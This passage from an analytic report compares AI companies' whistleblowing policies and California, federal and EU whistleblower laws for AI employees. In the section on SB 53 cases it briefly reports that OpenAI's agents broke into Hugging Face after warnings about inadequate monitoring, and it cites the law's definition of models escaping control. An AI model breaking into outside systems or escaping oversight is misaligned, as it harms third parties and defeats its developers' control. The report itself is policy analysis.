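Compliance then consults relevant experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision, or made it, with enough information. If it thinks so, it can leave the decision alone. Otherwise it may pass the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It tells the engineer when the review is over.

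OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of ordinary misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Its procedure for AI safety concerns, such as a model that might help someone make a pathogen, has no deadline, and the company says the procedure is not a formal investigation. Intentionally breaking a safety policy counts as misconduct, so reports of that follow the misconduct timetable.

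OpenAI also reminds staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", which is sensible in a company where people argue about risk every day. But if the managers saw the test result, discussed it properly and launched anyway, Compliance could find that the process had worked, and nobody outside OpenAI would have examined the decision. The engineer could still go to a public authority.

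OpenAI's policy falls short of the channel the letter asked for. A safety report may reach OpenAI's board if Compliance sends it there, and employees can contact regulators themselves. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff could also report to an external or independent third party, but its policy names only public authorities. An outside firm may supply the hotline's software, but that doesn't mean outside experts, such as biologists, read the reports.

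Anthropic's anonymous channel runs on software from NAVEX, a compliance company, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. When Anthropic staff described the system in 2024, users could upload documents, receive a random password and log in later to exchange messages. The site was open to the public, so employees could use it from a personal device or after leaving. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees Anthropic's safety framework. Someone who distrusted that officer could go to the board instead, but the director responsible was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive. Anthropic has since added reporting channels, but the Future of Life Institute gave the company's 2026 policy zero out of ten on whether it has a separate route for complaints about senior executives.

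Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for testing and safeguarding its models. A separate, unpublished policy covers other misconduct. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also mentions an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions. Tying the anonymous channel to the RSP gives people who report breaches a definite standard to cite, but the channel covers less whenever Anthropic weakens the RSP. The index criticised Anthropic for weakening the RSP in 2026, when the company retreated from earlier commitments to pause.

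The other companies disclose less. Google told the institute in 2025 that it allows anonymous reports and has technical measures to protect the sender. xAI said it accepts anonymous reports but described no such measures, and it listed managers, lawyers and human resources staff as internal recipients. Meta is developing a procedure for reporting AI risks. All reports would end up with an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer is rushing a launch may hesitate to use the procedure.

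Employees at all five companies largely have to trust that their reports will stay anonymous. They can avoid using a work laptop, but they can't check how the company handles a report. The index found no evidence that an outside auditor has certified any of the five whistleblowing systems.

### Criticism inside and outside the company

OpenAI says in its policy that it expects, values and protects "robust and good faith internal discussion". The letter also asked for a general right to raise concerns with the public, which the policy does not include.

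How companies treat staff who object is better evidence than a policy, but the cases are hard to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior executive, within weeks of her objecting to a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies discriminating. An AI engineer at Google DeepMind has told a British employment tribunal that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. By contrast, Joshua Achiam kept his job at OpenAI after publicly criticising the company's subpoenas in 2025.

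A few disputed cases can't show how most employees feel. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes answers from an anonymous survey of people in the industry. One person found it uncomfortable even to ask about the whistleblowing procedure. Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". These are individual replies, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's questions. The companies could provide much better evidence by publishing regular staff surveys. As a mark of good practice, the Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70 percent of staff should agree they can raise safety concerns without fear.

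The index also scored each policy on whether it protects people who report AI risks to dedicated outside safety bodies. Anthropic and Google scored ten out of ten, and OpenAI scored zero. A few months later, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had worked closely with such bodies.

### Publishing confidential information

OpenAI's policy conflicts with the letter's most contested request, which was to protect employees who publish confidential information as a last resort. The policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as an example of misconduct, and it makes no exception for employees who have already tried the hotline.

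Google comes closest to accepting the request, but only in answers to a survey. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they protect staff who go to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. Google DeepMind chose the most protective answer. Based on its survey replies, the 2026 index gave Google ten out of ten for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. But Google also said in the survey that its agreements contain clauses that limit public disclosure. Without seeing the policy, a DeepMind researcher's lawyer could not tell whether the protection would override those clauses.

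OpenAI chose the same answer about outside disclosure but added a note that mentioned only government agencies, and it received five out of ten. Anthropic, Meta and xAI received zero, although Anthropic had also chosen the most protective answer in 2025. The difference probably arose because the institute based Anthropic's 2026 score on its published policy, which is sounder evidence than a survey reply.

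OpenAI is already subject to a limited version of the fourth principle in Europe. According to an appendix to its policy, EU law may protect someone who goes to the media if they reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. The policy gives an engineer in San Francisco no equivalent protection. OpenAI is describing a legal duty rather than making a promise, but the appendix shows that a company can operate under such a rule.

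### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025, AIWI and a coalition of scholars and nonprofits asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. According to a press release from Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German group, OpenAI was the only frontier company that had done so. The campaign also asked for evidence that the whistleblowing systems work, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, and how many of the people who made them later left the company.

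Two companies responded to at least part of this. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that it expected to share more soon, and it has since published its policy on RSP breaches. OpenAI replaced its 2024 policy on raising concerns, which Transformer had found general and short on specific protections. AIWI and a group of experts had reviewed the old version and sent OpenAI their findings. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI helped shape the revision, so it was not a neutral judge, but the new text is certainly more detailed.

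The campaign is a clearer example than the 2024 letter of a narrow demand working. It asked each company to publish a document it already had, which required little of them. But by the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had not published a full policy, and none of the five companies was publishing evidence of how well its system worked.

The latest index scored whistleblowing policies out of ten in five areas. Its panel of seven experts also graded each company's overall governance. Three of the four governance indicators were about whistleblowing.

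| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Quality checks on the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability grade | B | C | C- | D+ | F |

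The small differences between the top three averages mean little. The institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so a low score can reflect either secrecy or a bad policy. It also gave credit for unpublished policies that companies described in the survey, which is why Google scored slightly higher than OpenAI, whose policy is public. An earlier Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies, which AIWI cites, put Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

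Some individual scores are also doubtful. The index gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it. The panel also had a tie to the 2024 letter, which one of its members, Stuart Russell, had endorsed. The zeros for quality checks are more persuasive because they agree with AIWI's finding that no company publishes results.

### Security and trade secrets

OpenAI (2026) says it distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It says its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, because its technology matters to US national security. That is a good reason to stop an engineer from posting model weights or the details of a dangerous biological test. Nobody can take such material back once it is on the internet, and the engineer may be wrong about the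 danger that seemed to justify publishing it.

But OpenAI's rules go further than protecting trade secrets requires. Its current policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as misconduct, whether or not a trade secret is involved. The policy therefore also covers facts that would be no use to a rival, such as OpenAI having ignored a warning.

Secrecy is even harder to justify for the whistleblowing policies themselves, because, as AIWI points out, they describe procedures and contain no trade secrets. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees", but that doesn't explain why outsiders shouldn't see it. Meta answered that its staff can read the full policy and that its public code of conduct summarises it.

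Companies have a better case for withholding some results. If a company receives only two safety reports in a year, publishing their subjects could reveal who made them. Publishing totals over several years instead would reduce that risk. According to a 2024 study that AIWI cites, 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies already publish some statistics on whistleblowing cases.

Security concerns also don't explain why no independent organisation receives employees' reports. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had shared unpublished information about the design of its monitoring systems and its rules on biological content with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. OpenAI evidently trusts some outsiders with sensitive material when it chooses what they see, but the letter asked for employees to be able to choose what to share too.

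## Have the letters changed the law?

The letters have probably changed California law, though less than their signers wanted, and they have not yet changed federal law. The best-documented line of influence runs from the Right to Warn letter through the whistleblower clause of SB 1047 to SB 53. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 protects some employees of frontier AI companies who report a danger to officials, even if the company has broken no law, but it does not protect employees who take the same warning to the public.

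### From the letter to SB 1047

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard SB 1047 on 18 June 2024, two weeks after the letter appeared. Its staff analysis for the hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with three paragraphs of the letter. The staff misdated the letter by two days and attributed it to OpenAI employees alone. But they took up its complaint that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks, and presented the bill as a way to strengthen those obligations.

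The staff analysis quotes the letter, but that doesn't show that the letter changed anyone's vote, and the Senate had already passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May. According to the same analysis, however, Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to work with the Assembly's judiciary committee on expanding the whistleblower protections. By mid-August the bill contained a much wider whistleblower clause.

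| | The clause in June 2024, as the committee summarised it | The clause in the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| What an employee could report | That the developer was breaking the bill's rules | The same, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether or not the employer had broken a law |
| Which models | Models covered by the bill | Any AI model, for reports of danger |
| Who could receive the report | The Attorney General | The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner |
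| Who had protection | Employees | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm |

The June clause would have protected the engineer with the pathogen test only if the engineer had reason to believe the company was breaking the bill's rules. The final clause in *SB 1047* dropped that condition for reports of danger, including reports about models that cost too little to train for the rest of the bill to apply.

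Vox's reporting may also have influenced the committee. The Markup noted that the committee's recommendation followed both the letter and Vox's reports on OpenAI's exit contracts and the break-up of a safety group at the company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add the protections because insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. Vox's reports explain that reason at least as well as the letter does, since Vox had published the contracts themselves.

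Lawmakers extended whistleblower protection to cover dangers that break no law, which fits the letter better than the news about OpenAI's contracts. A legislator who had read only about the contracts would most naturally have tried to ban them. The signers had identified the gap in protection for legal but dangerous conduct when they wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Bauer-Kahan also argued that protection should extend beyond the known risks of AI, because these systems may cause harms that nobody can predict yet.

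But the idea was much older than the letter. Federal employees had long been able to report a substantial danger to the public without identifying a broken law, so any whistleblower lawyer could have suggested the same for AI. The bill already had a whistleblower clause, which the committee did not list among its own amendments, so the letter is unlikely to be why the clause existed. Most probably Vox's reports persuaded lawmakers that there was a problem, and the letter helped them see that banning reprisals for reporting lawbreaking would not solve it. No legislator has said publicly which document changed the clause, so this is an inference from the timing and wording.

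The Right to Warn letter addressed its four principles to companies and contained no requests to lawmakers. Lawmakers took up its account of what was wrong with the law, but the four principles did not appear in the bill as such.

### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier AI, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Wiener had meanwhile brought back the least disputed parts of SB 1047 in a new bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the bill's subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", although by then the bill also had transparency rules. In an analysis of an earlier version, the California Senate Judiciary Committee said there was a "clear" need for stronger protection of experts who warn about AI, given how opaque the models are and how little the law regulates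 them. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) links the final protections to concerns that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had raised.

In July 2025 the bill still covered all employees and contractors of the largest developers. It would also have barred developers from preventing outside firms that assess catastrophic risks from reporting their findings to the Attorney General. The last amendment narrowed the protection for reporting dangers so that it covered only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, this gave the companies what they wanted, which was less risk of bad publicity or exposed trade secrets. The article's source for the companies' motives is Sunny Gandhi of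 Encode, a group that sponsored the bill and so represents one side of the negotiation.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have stricter duties. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold by late January 2026, and only OpenAI also passed the revenue threshold. If that was right, a safety researcher at Anthropic or Google DeepMind may have had no protection under the new whistleblower clause when it took effect. Companies have trained larger models since, so the law probably covers more companies now.

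A covered employee may report that the company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

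The last condition leaves a strange gap. The employees who backed SB 1047 in September 2024 had warned about biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, an employee can report that a model would help someone build a biological weapon. But if the model would help a criminal shut down a power grid, the definition excludes the danger, no matter how many people might die, because a person is directing the attack.

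The employee may take the report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. A company may not make or enforce any contract that prevents this, including a confidentiality agreement. Developers above the revenue threshold must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the company's response, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing.

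The law is most generous to employees in its remedies. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief before the trial, and that order stays in force even if the company appeals. The judge must also consider whether the case will frighten other employees, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

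### Two employees and one test result

Suppose the engineer with the pathogen test works at a company subject to all of SB 53. Testing models for biological risks is the engineer's job, so the engineer is almost certainly a covered employee. The result suggests that the model would give expert-level help with a weapon that could kill more than 50 people. The engineer sends the result to the Attorney General, and three weeks later the company dismisses the engineer, citing poor performance. In court, the engineer shows that the manager had praised the same work before learning of the report. The company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway, and a judge may order it to take the engineer back while the case continues.

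A product manager on the same launch reads the result in a shared document and also sends it to the Attorney General. The clause on dangers doesn't apply, because the product manager schedules releases and isn't responsible for managing safety incidents. But section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports a breach of a statute. SB 53 has added to the breaches they can report by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. If the framework rules out releasing a model with such a result, the launch is illegal and the product manager is protected. If it requires only that senior staff weigh the results, and they did, the decision was lawful and the company may dismiss the product manager for reporting it.

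| Report | Engineer | Product manager | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous but lawful launch, to the Attorney General | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A breach of the company's published framework, to the Attorney General | Protected | Protected | Probably not protected |
| Either of these, to a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The product manager's protection therefore depends on how the company worded its framework. Staff have more to report when a company's promises are precise, which gives the company an incentive to keep them vague. The final version of SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported the danger, as well as contractors whose work involved such risks.

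It is also unclear who is covered. LawAI thinks the definition might include anyone who works on information security, since theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, or only a few members of the safety team. Courts may have to decide. The product manager in the example might persuade a court that scheduling a release is part of managing risk, but few people would want to risk their job on that argument.

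A real case is harder to judge than the pathogen test. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Sayidali and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen such an escape and told a government body. Under SB 53, the employee could have argued that a model escaping its developer's control is one of the listed kinds of incident. But they would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. An employee who expected only a break-in at another company, which is roughly what happened, would have had a weak case.

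### Use since January 2026

Outsiders can't yet tell how many employees have used SB 53. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General does not have to publish totals until 2027, when the first annual summary is due. The summaries will give only anonymous, combined figures, which may reveal little if just one or two people come forward in a year, because the Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

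Meanwhile, California Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI, as his office announced on 15 November in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The two employees had reportedly told OpenAI's executives something similar, but Bonta may not have learned it from an employee. The Hugging Face breach was public, and he had already subpoenaed the company for information.

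Even a protected report may achieve nothing. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Bonta could pass the pathogen engineer's report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 would not let him stop the launch. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch thought the protections were too weak as written, but argued that the state could make up for much of this by interpreting them generously.

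### The federal bill

In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would protect whistleblowers nationwide. Two other Republicans and three Democrats joined him. Under the bill, employees could safely report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify, and the product manager in the example would not have to be responsible for safety incidents to be protected. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a summary on a site that tracks bills, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win back their job and double their lost pay.

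The letter's influence is harder to trace here than in California. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley bases his case for the bill on AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, which again suggests that the exit contracts mattered as much as the letter. The one direct link is that William Saunders attached the letter to his testimony before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was one of the bill's first sponsors. Hawley had criticised technology companies for years, so he may have needed little persuading.

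By June 2026 the bill was still in the committee it was sent to on the day Grassley introduced it, although 22 organisations had written to the committee's chairman in support. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. The amendment also covered contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought it gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. If this Congress does not enact the protections before it ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

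Any change the letters make to federal law would come in a different Congress. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Democrats will take over the majority in January. The coalition is the Chamber of Progress, which opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53 in California. Grassley's bill has sponsors from both parties, so the change of majority won't necessarily hurt it.

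A separate House proposal could give employees federal protection but remove some of the protection California gave them. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, includes a section against retaliation towards AI whistleblowers. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

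If Congress passed such a ban, SB 53 would be an obvious target, because it applies only to companies that train very large models. Section 1102.5 would probably survive, since it covers every industry. But the product manager would then lose protection as well, because a company that ignored its safety framework might no longer be breaking any enforceable California law. Much would depend on whether the federal section covered the same people and dangers.

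In December 2025, President Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York protects whistleblowers more broadly than California, but not because of the letters. Section 740 of the state's labour law protects workers in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and since 2022 it has covered former employees and many independent contractors. LawAI notes that a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. Workers are normally required to try to tell their employer first, and the law covers reports to public bodies but not to newspapers. The RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, had no whistleblower section like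 SB 53's when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and section 740 made one less necessary.

Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception. Since January 2025, its general whistleblower law has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois legislators passed that change in spring 2024, before the Right to Warn letter appeared. An engineer in Chicago therefore has broader protection on this point than the product manager in San Francisco, where far more frontier AI staff work.

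The European Union goes further on disclosure to the public. Its AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with protection starting on 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of protection for relatives a serious omission, because in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI.

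Since November 2025, people who work with AI companies have also been able to report to the European Commission's AI Office through an encrypted channel that lets them stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions. Someone in California can do so too, but the directive works through the laws of EU member states, so it would probably not stop an American employer from firing them.

Under the EU's rules, a report has to concern a breach of the law or an attempt to get round it, whereas under SB 53 a danger alone can be enough. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a reckless launch may itself be a breach. The letters can't have caused the EU's rules, since the EU adopted the directive in 2019 and had agreed the text of the AI Act before June 2024.

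### The four principles in law

The American laws and bills are narrower than the Right to Warn letter's four principles. They mostly cover reports to officials and do little to protect employees who criticize their company publicly.

| Principle | SB 53 | Federal bill (not law) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contracts that ban criticism | Bans only contracts that stop protected reports | Makes such contracts unenforceable against whistleblowers | Contracts can't remove the right to report |
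| Anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous internal channel at large companies; directors see the reports | Protects reports inside the company and to government | Confidential channels at companies with 50 or more workers, and at public authorities |
| Open criticism | No | No | Only in the cases below |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other routes fail | No | No | Yes, if officials or the company fail to act in time, or the danger is imminent |

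SB 53 comes closest to the second principle. Its internal channel resembles the one the signers asked for, but the company runs it, no independent organisation receives the reports, and the law does not forbid the company from trying to identify who sent one. LawAI observes that an employee who reports a concern through the channel in good faith but without "reasonable cause" has no claim under the section if managers identify and punish them.

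The EU's rule on publication comes close to the fourth principle of the June 2024 letter, which was its most disputed request. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns already describes the EU rule. AIWI has asked Congress to add similar protection to Grassley's bill for cases where other channels have failed or would be useless, or where the danger is imminent and serious.

### How wide the protection should be

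Companies mainly worry that wider protection would expose their secrets. For reports to officials, the law already addresses much of this concern. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records and requires the Attorney General to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report on. The concern is harder to address for publication, because officials can keep a dangerous test result confidential, but publishing it makes it available to anyone. The EU's conditions reduce that risk but don't remove it, because an employee may sincerely believe that officials have failed to act when they are still investigating.

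There is also a case for protecting only specialists. Those who assess the risks are likely to understand them best, so their reports should be better informed, as LawAI acknowledges. A receptionist who overhears half a conversation about a pathogen may misunderstand it. But a narrow rule excludes people who see things the safety team doesn't, such as an engineer who notices that someone has switched off a monitoring system. It also makes retaliation easier, because a company could move a researcher who has reported a problem to a job without safety duties, where they might have no protection if they report another.

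Similar reasoning applies to the threshold of 50 casualties. A high threshold prevents the flood of complaints about minor faults that California's lawmakers wanted to avoid, but it also requires employees to make a calculation that experts struggle with. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a model will help someone kill several hundred people. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material risk", but doesn't specify how probable the deaths must be. A cautious tester might therefore withhold exactly the kind of warning the law was meant to encourage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the "substantial and specific danger" standard, which federal employees have used for decades without courts requiring a catastrophe first.

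An employer might also object that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a report to gain protection under SB 53, and the company would then have to prove its reasons for the dismissal to a high standard. This could happen, but SB 53 lets a company discipline or dismiss someone for unrelated conduct even while a temporary order protects them. A company that has kept honest records of the poor work should be able to show that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

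The penalties are small compared with the companies' revenue. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. That is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum to count as large under SB 53. Breaking SB 53's transparency rules can cost up to $1 million. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more than the retaliation fine, but only if the employee can afford to wait for the result.

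Even the federal bill might not protect employees from losing vested equity, the threat that Daniel Kokotajlo faced. Sayidali and colleagues note that a court might not treat the cancellation of shares as retaliation, especially if the company is private and nobody can say what the shares are worth. They proposed adding a sentence that expressly forbids canceling shares in retaliation.

They also argued that invalidating a non-disclosure agreement after someone has spoken does little for a person who is still deciding whether to speak. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The Securities and Exchange Commission treats the agreement itself as an offence, whether or not it has silenced anyone, and one company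 paid an $18 million penalty in fiscal year 2024. A similar rule for AI would have applied to OpenAI's exit contracts from the day the company wrote them.
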